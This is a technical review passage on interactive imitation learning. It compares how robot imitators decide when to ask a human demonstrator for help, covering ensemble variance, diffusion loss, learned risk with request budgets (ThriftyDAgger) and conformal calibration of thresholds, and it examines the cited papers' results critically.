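Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found ensembles much less prone to confident mistakes than Monte Carlo dropout. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage shrinks when the individual networks are well calibrated. In the driving simulation by Kelly and colleagues, high disagreement was associated with many more collisions.

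But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs. The ensemble detects an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to respond differently. Networks with the same architecture and the same data may well make the same mistake, which makes the variance misleadingly small.

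*Deeply Uncertain* (2020) contains an example of this from a physics prediction task. When the true values lay above the training range, every model's predictions stayed near the top of that range. All the methods tested, including ensembles, underestimated their uncertainty far enough from the training data. A driving ensemble could fail the same way at a hairpin sharper than any in the recordings, if all its members chose the sharpest steering angle they had been trained on.

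Disagreement may also be less reliable when the input is large. According to *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the belief that networks disagree on inputs far from their training data rests largely on small, low-dimensional examples. On large photograph collections, disagreement was a poor detector of unfamiliar images. The pendulum's state is just two numbers, so its clear result may not carry over to a robot with a camera.

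The evidence from image-based driving is mixed. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, used the disagreement of five networks as a training reward in a racing game. The reward was +1 below a threshold, set at the 98th percentile of disagreement on the demonstrations, and −1 above it. With a single demonstration, the best checkpoint scored 61% or 112% higher than the best cloned policy, depending on the demonstrator, but they picked that checkpoint by the true game score. With one type of learner, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so the reward was almost always +1. The networks may have agreed even in unfamiliar situations, or the car may have met few of them. The formula also scales disagreement by the size of the action, so an action near zero counts as certain however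 much the networks disagree.

In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) tested whether ensemble variance predicts failure. They let a simulated robot arm attempt each task 100 times and recorded whether the variance crossed the threshold for requesting help. When one demonstrator had taught the arm to push an object, the variance crossed the threshold in every failed attempt, but also in 89% of the successful ones. When the arm had learned from two demonstrators who turned the object in opposite directions, the variance crossed it in only 29% of the failed attempts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the diverging plans raised the variance on the training data. The threshold is a percentile of that variance, so it rose too, and unfamiliar situations no longer stood out.

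They report an even lower rate, 22%, for a plugging task, but the figures for that task contain an error. They give the accuracy as 22% on failing attempts, 27% on successful ones and 37% overall, but the overall accuracy has to lie between the other two.

### CubeDAgger keeps the ensemble

*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) keeps the ensemble but changes three other parts of the method. First, it adds a training constraint that keeps the networks' largest distance from the demonstrator's action above zero but within the chosen threshold. Because training fits the ensemble's spread to the threshold, the user doesn't have to choose a threshold to suit an unknown spread, as they do with EnsembleDAgger. The constraint applies only to recorded situations, so it doesn't guarantee that the spread will fit the threshold in new ones.

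Second, the robot carries out a weighted combination of the networks' actions and the demonstrator's, with more weight on the demonstrator when the networks' uncertainty is high, so control no longer jumps between them. Third, the method adds slowly varying noise to the networks' actions, which leads the robot into a wider range of situations without making it shake.

In three simulated tasks with 21 random seeds each, CubeDAgger's imitators coped better with disturbances than EnsembleDAgger's. Performance during data collection rarely fell below the demonstrator's worst case. Kobayashi then had a human teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the robot kept control early in each episode and made mistakes. The human learned to give exaggerated commands to get control back, and the sudden switches drove the robot into walls. After 30 minutes of teaching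 with CubeDAgger, the robot scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. The imitators from EnsembleDAgger and from a version of CubeDAgger with fast noise never scooped all three, but each method had only one training session because the human found teaching with either method too tiring.

CubeDAgger makes shared control safer and more comfortable, but the demonstrator still has to act at every step.

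### Reading uncertainty from a diffusion policy

A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. It can learn several distinct ways to do a task without averaging them. During training, the builder adds noise to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict the noise or an equivalent quantity. Diff-DAgger uses the error of that prediction as its signal:

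1. The policy generates a plan for the next few actions.
2. The system adds noise to this plan in many random ways and measures the network's average prediction error, the *diffusion loss*.
3. If the loss stays above a high percentile of its values on the training data, usually the 99th, for one or two steps, the demonstrator takes over.

Near the van, plans to pass on the left and on the right both resemble the training data, so both have a low loss and the system continues without asking. With the two disagreeing demonstrators, this test caught every failing attempt, but it also asked in 48% of the successful ones. After training on the same number of demonstrations, the image-based policy for plugging in a charger succeeded in 84% of attempts, against 49% for behaviour cloning and 37% for the ensemble method. A real arm put bread in a toaster in 95% of attempts, against 80% for behaviour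 cloning, but with 20 attempts each, the difference is only three successes.

He and colleagues measure uncertainty differently in the same kind of policy. Their system samples positions close to the robot's gripper, computes the direction in which the policy would move each one to remove noise, and then clusters these directions. The uncertainty is the average difference in direction between clusters plus a small multiple of the spread within them. When the uncertainty exceeds the 95th percentile of its values on held-out data, a human steers for a few steps.

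They counted how many steps of human help each method needed to succeed every time. In a simulated cup-stacking task about 148 steps long, their method needed 5.4 steps of help, compared with 21.2 for ThriftyDAgger and 32.0 for Diff-DAgger. On four tasks with a real robot, the human steered for 6% to 17% of the steps. They also tried the plain variance of the policy's outputs on the cup task. The variance was highest during the easy approach to the first cup and low at the moment of insertion, where the robot failed.

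The two methods disagree about whether the robot should ask at a fork. Two well-recorded routes in opposite directions produce a low diffusion loss, so Diff-DAgger does not ask, but He and colleagues' measure is high, so their robot does. Diff-DAgger is right not to ask about the van, but the robot should ask about the drawers, as He and colleagues' does. The demonstrations don't show which case applies, so a builder has to know whether the people using the robot care which option it takes.

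### Measuring familiarity without comparing actions

Biré and colleagues look only at the situation, not at actions. Their method, RND-DAgger, uses *random network distillation*. One network has fixed random weights, so its outputs are arbitrary. A second network learns to reproduce those outputs on the situations in the dataset. It does this well on similar situations, but its error tends to be large elsewhere. The demonstrator takes over when the squared error exceeds a threshold and keeps control until the error has stayed below that threshold for a set number of steps.

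Variety in the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't affect this signal. If the van is in the dataset, it is familiar, whichever side the demonstrator chose. For the same reason, the signal also can't be used to detect that an imitator has learned to drive into the van. Biré and colleagues report that RND-DAgger matched or beat earlier methods in final performance in two video games and a simulated running task, and needed less of the expert's time.

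In TubeDAgger, Lemmel and colleagues build the tube by reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can get to from a given set of starting points. Before training, the method runs the demonstrator from many starting points and forms the tube by fitting an ellipsoid around the states it reaches at each time step. During training, the method measures the current state's distance from the centre of that time step's ellipsoid, as a fraction of the radius. The demonstrator takes over when this fraction rises above one threshold, such as 0.7, and hands back control when it falls below a lower one, such as 0.2. A car that has waited ten seconds at a red light could trigger a takeover while standing safely in its lane, because the demonstrator would be somewhere else by then.

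On HalfCheetah, control changed hands 84 times on average before the imitator could do the task, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger, but the final reward was 15% lower. For a simulated four-legged robot, the main results show 15% fewer handovers than EnsembleDAgger, while the appendix shows 96% fewer, so the size of the reduction is unclear. Lemmel and colleagues also claim that the thresholds need no tuning for each task, but their own HalfCheetah results make this doubtful, since the median reward ranged from 7,338 to −340 across four pairs of thresholds.

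## Asking when the task is likely to fail, within a budget: ThriftyDAgger

Ensemble variance misses bottlenecks, which are familiar situations where a small error ruins the task. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of bringing a fork close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a shelf without knocking over the objects next to it. SafeDAgger's deviation can also miss bottlenecks, because it doesn't reflect how much precision a situation requires.

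ThriftyDAgger keeps ensemble variance as its measure of *novelty* and adds an estimate of *risk*, the chance that the imitator fails the task from the current situation. The user sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the system may call for help, and the method works out the thresholds for both signals.

### Learning how likely failure is

Let G be the set of situations in which the task is done, for example those with a ring over its peg. The system must be able to recognise them. A network Q̂(s, a) estimates the chance of reaching G if the robot takes action a in situation s and the imitator chooses every action after that. Success after k steps counts as γᵏ, where γ is a discount slightly below 1, and failure counts as 0. Then

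risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a).

Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999. The longest episode in their main experiment is 175 steps, and a success that is certain to come 175 steps later still has a value of 0.983, so Q̂ is close to the probability of success.

The network trains on single steps, each consisting of a situation s, an action a and the next situation s′. Training minimises

½ [Q̂(s, a) − y]²,

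where y = 1 if s is in G, and otherwise y = γ Q̂(s′, the imitator's action in s′). In words, the estimate for each situation moves towards the estimate for the one that followed it, and only the goal has a fixed value. If the network gives 0.8 now and 0.6 for the next step, y is about 0.6 and the first estimate comes down. Over many steps, information about success spreads backwards from the goal.

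The formula has no matching fixed value for failure. If a ring is wedged against its peg and nothing changes from step to step, y is 0.9999 times the current estimate, so training barely lowers it. A network that predicted certain success everywhere would have a loss close to zero. The experiments below suggest that the trained network still separated risky situations from others to some degree, and Hoque and colleagues point out that this is all it has to do. But its scores are better read as a ranking than as probabilities.

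The network's training data include the demonstrator's steps and the imitator's own, with extra episodes in which the imitator acts alone, so they contain examples of failure. On the mountain road from the earlier sections, a risk estimate could in principle identify the cliff edge that novelty and deviation both miss, but only if the training data included some cars that had gone over it.

### Calling the demonstrator and returning control

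While the imitator is acting, the system calls the demonstrator if

novelty > N **or** risk > R.

While the demonstrator is acting, the system returns control if

(imitator's action − demonstrator's action)² < D **and** risk < r,

where r is lower than R. The second rule can use the true difference between the actions because the demonstrator is supplying actions anyway. Its stricter risk threshold prevents control from bouncing back and forth around a single value.

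The novelty test also guards against errors in the risk test. Hoque and colleagues trust the learned risk estimate only near the situations it was trained on, and anywhere else high novelty should already have triggered a call to the demonstrator. This works only if the ensemble assigns high novelty to unfamiliar situations, and the previous section showed that it sometimes doesn't.

ThriftyDAgger adds the demonstrator's actions to the imitator's dataset. After each episode, it retrains the imitator and the risk network and recomputes N, R and r.

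### What a 1% budget means

Suppose the budget is 1% and the imitator has visited 1,000 situations. The method sorts their risk scores and places R between the 990th and the 991st, so that ten scores lie above it. It sets N the same way from the novelty scores. The lower risk threshold r is the median, halfway between the 500th and 501st risk scores. D is the average squared difference between the imitator's and the demonstrator's actions in the situations where the demonstrator acted.

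Each test now flags ten situations, but the system calls for help if *either* does. The total therefore ranges from 10 situations (1%), if both tests flag the same ones, to 20 (2%), if they have none in common. If the scores are independent, the expected share is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. A builder who wants at most 1% in total could give each test half the budget, but this guarantees the limit only on the past scores, because the next episode may contain harder situations and retraining changes the scores.

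With a 1% budget, Hoque and colleagues measured switching rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, which add up to 1.94%. They describe each rate as approximately within the budget. Their training totals show 84 handovers in the 5,847 steps under the imitator's control, or 1.4%. The 1.94% and 1.4% figures are compatible if some steps crossed both thresholds, but both exceed the 1% budget.

The budget also covers only the start of each intervention. Hoque and colleagues limit starts because they assume that switching burdens the human more than steering does. To regain control, the imitator has to reach a situation less risky than half of those it has visited, which can take a long time. In the same experiment, with a budget of 1%, the demonstrator acted for 4,153 of 10,000 steps, or about 42%.

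### The ring and the cable

In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Grasping and threading are both bottlenecks. A human gave 30 demonstrations totalling 2,687 actions, then helped through a keyboard during 10,000 steps of training. The simulator paused until the human pressed a key, so the human didn't have to react quickly. Behaviour cloning used 45 demonstrations to make up for the lack of later help.

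The table includes results for LazyDAgger, a SafeDAgger variant with longer interventions, and for two cut-down versions of ThriftyDAgger. The averages per episode cover only successful training episodes. The last column covers all episodes and equals the reported totals minus the initial demonstrations.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Handovers per episode | Demonstrator's actions per episode | Demonstrator's actions in 10,000 steps |
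|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24/100 | – | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 3.89 | 19.8 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 1.46 | 13.2 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 1.49 | 20.3 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 0.79 | 35.1 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 0.99 | 7.8 | 936 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 0.88 | 43.6 | 4,153 |

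ThriftyDAgger's imitator performed best when acting without help, and the full method beat both versions with one signal removed. But it also learned from more than twice as much help as HG-DAgger's imitator, which partly explains its 16-point lead over HG-DAgger. The amount of help doesn't explain all the differences between methods, since the version without novelty used 2,555 actions and did no better than the version without risk, which used 936. Each row appears to come from a single training run, so the order might change with another run.

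The averages per episode make ThriftyDAgger look more sparing with handovers than it was, because LazyDAgger failed more often and the averages leave out the handovers in its failed episodes. Across all training episodes, ThriftyDAgger made 84 handovers and LazyDAgger made 82.

After training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded with help in all 20 test episodes, but 20 is too few to establish a low failure rate. During training, the imitator and demonstrator together failed in 10 of 86 episodes, while HG-DAgger, where the human watched throughout, had no failures in 83. In a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger and its demonstrator failed in 9 of 120 training episodes, compared with 1 of 125 for HG-DAgger. After training on this task, ThriftyDAgger's imitator succeeded without help in 52 of 100 test episodes, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger's. It succeeded in only 8 without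 the novelty test and 31 without the risk test.

The physical test used a surgical robot that had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by small camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of training with help, ThriftyDAgger's imitator succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and all 15 with help. HG-DAgger's succeeded in 10 alone and all 15 with help. Behaviour cloning, which received no extra demonstrations here, failed every time. The two interactive methods used similar amounts of help, 347 and 301 actions, and the difference of two successes in 15 attempts alone could easily be due to chance.

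The better argument for ThriftyDAgger is that it performed comparably to HG-DAgger without a human watching all the time. Not needing constant attention also helped in a user study where each person supervised three robots.

### A budget for questions is not a limit on errors

A quantile threshold flags the riskiest 1% of situations, however high or low their risk. Suppose an early imitator would fail in 100 of 1,000 situations. Even if the risk network ranked them perfectly, the risk test would flag only the worst ten. The imitator would get help in the other 90 only if an intervention was already under way or the novelty test flagged them. After more training, the imitator might fail in only two of the 1,000, but the risk test would still flag ten, eight of them unnecessarily.

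Cai and colleagues object to preset rates because the criterion does not adjust as the imitator becomes competent. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget, with more requests during training than in deployment, or fewer at night when people are less available. That would help with workload, but whoever sets the budget would still need to know how good the imitator is.

A builder could instead fix the risk threshold, so that the imitator asks for help whenever its estimated chance of failure exceeds, say, 5%. This would meaningfully limit the risk the imitator accepts only if an estimate of 5% meant failing one time in 20, and it would not fix the number of requests. ThriftyDAgger uses ranks, so it doesn't need accurate probabilities, but it also makes no claim about the error rate. Gao and colleagues likewise note that the thresholds control how often the robot gets help, while the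 value of that help depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

A small per-step budget can also allow many requests per task. In a 100-step task, a 1% budget amounts to one request per attempt. ThriftyDAgger came close to that rate in training, with 84 handovers in 86 episodes. At that rate, even a robot that nearly always succeeds would interrupt someone on most attempts.

### Reward-DAgger: asking when progress stalls

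Li and colleagues' Reward-DAgger uses the robot's estimated progress instead of a learned risk. A pretrained model called Robometer-4B estimates progress as a number from 0 to 1, and the gate checks the recent estimates for two patterns.

A *short* window of 75 steps catches sudden losses, such as a dropped cup. The gate computes the rank correlation between time and progress, which is +1 if progress rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. It calls the demonstrator if this correlation is below −0.9 and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest value in the window. The second condition is necessary because rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a drop. Even a negligible slide from 0.600 to 0.598 has a correlation of −1 if progress falls at every step.

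A *long* window of 225 steps detects a robot that is stuck, perhaps repeatedly missing the same grasp. The gate calls the demonstrator if the correlation over this window is below 0, meaning there has been no upward trend. Neither test can trigger until its window is full.

In simulation, Li and colleagues measured how well the gate distinguished failing attempts from successful ones on four household tasks. Its score was the average of the share of failures in which it triggered and the share of successes in which it did not. With the best settings, the gate scored at least 0.96 on every task, the highest of the six methods tested. At settings that scored 0.95, however, it triggered in failing attempts only after 30% to 45% of the maximum episode length, on average.

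The settings worked well on new tasks if Li and colleagues had tuned them on enough other tasks. Settings tuned on one task lost up to 8 points of accuracy on average on other tasks. Tuning on three tasks mostly removed this loss, although settings tuned this way lost 11 points on another task in one case. Li and colleagues tuned the final settings on four tasks. On two others, the accuracy of these settings was within about a point of that of settings tuned directly on those tasks.

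Li and colleagues then used these settings unchanged on a real robot arm. They compared three methods over two rounds of corrections, with 20 attempts per measurement. Once the gate triggered, the human finished the episode.

| Task | Before corrections | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
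| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each attempt counts for five points, so most of these gaps amount to a few attempts. The difference in unnecessary requests is more informative. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often triggered requests during attempts that were going well, especially in the early rounds, while Reward-DAgger rarely did.

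Li and colleagues summarise this with a score that divides the success rate with help by one plus the share of episodes in which the human takes over. If the human took over every time and always succeeded, the score would be 0.5. After two rounds, Reward-DAgger scored between 0.59 and 0.77 on the four tasks and ThriftyDAgger between 0.42 and 0.56. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger was hardly better than having the human finish every attempt, and on the marker task it was worse. The success rates with help are partly hypothetical, though, because an annotator judged whether the human could still have rescued the robot when the gate triggered, and counted the attempt as a success if so.

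Training this gate doesn't require making the robot fail. But the gate has no budget for requests, so their number depends on how often progress stalls. It also reacts only after something has gone wrong, so Li and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts the outcome of the robot's next actions.

### Intervening before the error

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a robot-gated system of this kind. It learns how actions change the robot's surroundings, predicts where the imitator's next actions will lead, and asks for help if the predicted situations look risky. The error predictor and the imitator both keep learning during deployment.

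A model must be able to predict failures if a robot is to use it to decide when to ask for help. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined a predictive model that had adapted to a new scene using only successful robot runs. In 65 of 71 verified failures on a task with a cup, the model's forecast looked like a success, according to an automatic measure that was more lenient than human judges. In one example, the robot let go of the cup after the model had predicted that it would keep holding it. A robot that relied on this model would have carried on without asking in most of these cases. Further training that included failures cut the over-optimistic forecasts in two evaluations from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

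Two other methods predict only the imitator's movement and let a human judge the outcome. Both are human-gated, so they lack ThriftyDAgger's main advantage, but they are relevant to the question of when an intervention is most useful.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a human supervises a simulated car. Once a second, the screen shows where the car would go over the next ten steps if it repeated its current action. The human takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road.

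Early intervention keeps the car out of dangerous situations, so it collects no corrections there. The method therefore assumes that the human's action would also have been better than the imitator's in the next few predicted situations, and trains the imitator to prefer the human's action in all of them. Extending the correction over four steps worked best. Over longer stretches, the human's action stops being right for the predicted situation.

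After 10,000 steps of training with real people as demonstrators, the resulting imitator completed 76% of test drives, and the people had steered for 29% of the training steps. ThriftyDAgger's imitator completed 45% with people steering for 32% of the steps, and EnsembleDAgger's completed 36% with people steering for 38%, so the gain did not come from more help. When a program was the demonstrator, dropping the preference training cut success from 81% to 42%, so most of the benefit came from how the imitator learned from the corrections. All the tests were in simulation.

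Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, applied the idea to a real robot arm. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path in the room for the next second and a half, updated every half second. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over. While the operator is in control, the imitator keeps producing plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out. The method pairs each rejected plan with the movement the operator made instead, and trains the imitator to favour that movement.

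On four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, success averaged 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger with ordinary, later corrections. With a large pretrained policy on three of the tasks, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%, respectively. Every imitator learned from five episodes with corrections.

These comparisons change both when the corrections come and how the imitator learns from them. Jiang and colleagues separated the two effects in tests with few initial demonstrations, and found that timing alone made little difference. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the average success rate over the four tasks was 40% with early corrections and 37% with late ones. Early corrections combined with preference training gave 54%.

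Behaviour cloning on a mixture of two early and three late episodes gave 52%, almost as much, without preference training. This fits the oldest lesson of DAgger, that an imitator needs examples of recovery. Those examples are found mostly in late corrections.

Too many recoveries can also do harm. In 120 successful episodes each, imitators that cloned late corrections made 214 recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, while those that cloned early corrections made 21.

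## Setting the threshold and testing the result

The thresholds so far came from trial and error, from percentiles of the training data or, in ThriftyDAgger, from a budget for requests. A builder can't tell from any of them how often the imitator will go wrong without asking. With *conformal prediction*, the builder chooses a tolerable error rate and then calculates the threshold from held-out cases.

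### From an error rate to a threshold

Consider again the car with an ensemble of five networks, whose disagreement has no fixed scale. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that converts such a measure into a range of likely answers. For a tolerated error rate of 10%, it goes like this:

1. Set aside 99 situations that played no part in training, each with the demonstrator's steering.
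2. Score each situation by dividing the size of the imitator's steering error by the ensemble's standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. With n scores and an error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. (The Bayesian imitator in a later section has an unrelated parameter that is also called α.)
4. If that score is 2.5, draw a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the imitator's steering in each new situation.

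The demonstrator's steering will lie inside the range with a probability of at least 90% if the new situation comes from the same source as the other 99. The new situation's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are within the threshold. This holds however bad the networks are, but bad networks make the ranges too wide to be useful.

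On the familiar bend from the EnsembleDAgger example, the variance was 0.0002, so the range is 0.11 ± 0.035, compared with 0.05 ± 0.60 on the unfamiliar road. A builder could have the car ask the demonstrator whenever the range extends more than 0.05 to either side, the steering difference SafeDAgger allowed.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that the true coverage from 99 scores has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a particular car might get 87% or 93%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation is about 1 point. The "+ 1" in step 3 also matters when data are scarce. Without it, the 90% threshold from ten scores would be the ninth score, which gives only 82% coverage on average, according to a formula in *Reliable Statistical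 Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025).

### The calibration cases determine which error is limited

Robot builders often calibrate the threshold on successful runs only, which requires no examples of failure. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot. If future runs resemble the calibration runs, at most a share α of the successful ones will raise a false alarm. However, this method doesn't limit missed failures. With α set to 10%, a detector that produced random numbers would pass the same calibration and miss 90% of failures.

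To limit missed requests, the builder has to calibrate the threshold on runs in which the imitator failed. With 99 such runs, the builder records the highest warning score in each and sets the threshold at the tenth smallest of these scores. A new failing run then has a 10% chance of staying below the threshold. A 10% limit needs at least nine recorded failures, and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

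### What the 90% leaves out

Average coverage of 90% can mean 99% on straight roads and 45% on bends, if bends make up a sixth of the cases. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a simple score tends to give hard groups too little coverage and easy groups too much.

The average also includes situations where the car asks for help. If the car acts alone in 80% of situations, all the misses could fall among those, so the demonstrator's action could lie outside the range in up to 12.5% of them. If it acts alone in only 20%, the figure could be as high as 50%. The fallen branch is a miss of this kind, because the range is narrow enough for the car to act alone but the imitator's steering is off by 0.31.

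Nor does a rate per step carry over to a whole run. Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance at each step of missing a request it should have made, and the misses are independent. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

To keep that chance to 5%, the miss rate per step would have to be about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. But misses are rarely independent. If they came in blocks of 20 consecutive steps, the same 1% average would affect only about one run in ten. The harm from each miss depends on whether the demonstrator or the imitator can still recover.

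A builder can avoid this calculation by treating each run as a single case. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that takes the highest score in each successful calibration run, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) lets the threshold vary over time, which suits tasks where some stages always look riskier than others. Calibrating on 99 cases then requires 99 separate runs.

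### When the imitator's actions change the cases

The ranking argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change the probabilities. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this informally as requiring the distribution to stay the same across environments and over time.

Suppose the 99 calibration situations come from the demonstrator's laps, but the imitator drifts and spends 30% of its time near the verge, where its steering is always outside the range. Coverage then falls from 90% to 0.7 × 90% = 63%. Calibrating on the imitator's own laps helps, but only until further training changes the imitator. The threshold also affects which situations the car encounters, because a lower threshold brings in the demonstrator sooner, so the car never reaches the verge.

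*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies the general form of this problem, in which deploying a predictor changes the data it later receives. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a car driving among pedestrians who react to it. The method recalibrates after each update to the car's policy and widens the safety margin by a bound on how much the update can change the pedestrians' behaviour. The builder needs to know this bound beforehand.

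Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, show that the rate of label requests during training can differ greatly from the rate set at calibration. Their method, CRSAIL, requests a label when a situation is too far from its fifth-nearest neighbour in the demonstrator's data. They calibrate the distance threshold once, on runs of the first imitator, and describe the guarantee as only an idealised reference. On a simulated double pendulum, they chose a threshold that would have flagged 93% of the first imitator's situations, but CRSAIL requested labels for under 4% of steps over the whole of training, because the imitator improved and the dataset came to cover more situations.

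This decline was intended, and regular recalibration largely removed it. ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger each made nearly three times as many queries as CRSAIL on the pendulum, but ThriftyDAgger made fewer on a one-legged hopping robot. CRSAIL collects its labels after each episode, so it doesn't protect the robot during the episode.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how far a new one may move from it. It caps how many times more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to take any action. If the safe policy causes harm in 1% of cases and the cap is 3, the new policy can cause harm in at most 3% of the same kind of cases. The method sets the cap from the safe policy's record. Using calibration data to choose a policy ordinarily voids the guarantee, because the choice favours policies whose risk the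 data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues correct for this and prove a limit on expected harm. A demonstrator could serve as the safe policy, but a builder would have to estimate the probabilities of a human's actions from recordings, and the method doesn't include asking the human for help.

### Correcting the range during a run: ConformalDAgger

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, drop the assumption that the cases stay the same and correct the range as the robot works. Whenever the demonstrator supplies an action, their method, ConformalDAgger, adjusts the range around the imitator's action:

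new width = old width + (γ / p) × (miss − α).

Here "miss" is 1 if the demonstrator's action lay outside the range and 0 if it lay inside, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving the demonstrator's action at that step. If no action arrives, the width stays as it is. (The method adjusts the upper and lower sides separately.)

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and p = 1, a miss widens the range by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the width settles where about one action in ten is a miss. If actions arrive at only a fifth of the steps, each correction is five times larger to make up for the steps without an action.

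The robot asks for help when the range is wider than a second threshold. In the experiments, the demonstrator also supplied an action at random 20% of the time, and the method depends on this. If actions came only on request, a robot that was confidently wrong would never ask, so its range would stay narrow.

Zhao and colleagues bound the gap between the actual share of misses and α. For a constant step size γ, the bound is (B + γ/p) / (γT), where B is the largest possible error and T is the number of steps. With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the gap is at most 0.025 after 1,000 steps but 0.125 after 200. The method resets the range at the start of every episode, and the simulated episodes lasted at most about 200 steps, so a guarantee about the long-run average is of limited use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

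The bound has two further problems. It is stated for every sequence of cases, but it can only hold on average over which labels arrive, since the range would never change in a run with no labels, however often it missed. The proof also assumes that labels arrive independently of whether the robot is wrong. Real supervisors take over because the robot is going wrong, so their labels would contain too many misses and make the range too wide.

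In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to a goal, and the demonstrator switched goals partway through the experiment. The share of steps with human input rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger because its networks, trained on the old demonstrations, still made similar predictions. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's imitator was also closer to the new behaviour than EnsembleDAgger's. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the two methods did about equally well, so ConformalDAgger's clear advantage was in detecting a change in the demonstrator.

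ConformalDAgger still requires someone to choose a threshold by hand. With the threshold set to a width of 0.03, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger requested help 70% to 80% of the time before the goal changed. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger did not detect the new goal, while ConformalDAgger still adapted.

### Acting, asking or learning

Sometimes a robot needs help because it doesn't know what the user wants, like the robot with three drawers, and sometimes because it can't do the task. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate the two cases:

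1. The imitator proposes ten plans, and a learned model predicts the outcome of each.
2. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the outcomes in words. It then gives a probability to each distinct outcome and to "none of the above".
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold.
4. If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, a human steers, and the system learns a correction from the recording.

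The calibration set had 80 tasks with two or three decisions each, and the coverage target was 85%. Each task's score depends on the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any stage, and the threshold is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. Each task counts as one case, so similarity between its successive decisions does not invalidate the coverage guarantee. Retraining changes the imitator's plans, so calibration is repeated afterwards. The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct.

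The table shows the average share of steps with human intervention.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

A spoken question counts as a single step, which surely understates the interruption. After retraining on the same number of corrected runs, the new method succeeded in 34 of 40 cup trials, against 21 for HG-DAgger and 18 for EnsembleDAgger. But it had already succeeded in 30 before any retraining, so most of its lead came from choosing among ten plans and asking questions, neither of which the other two methods could do.

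### A test procedure

The cup trials also show why a success rate is not enough. These are the counts for Yuan and colleagues' method in 40 trials:

| | Succeeded | Asked when it needed help | Failed without asking | Asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
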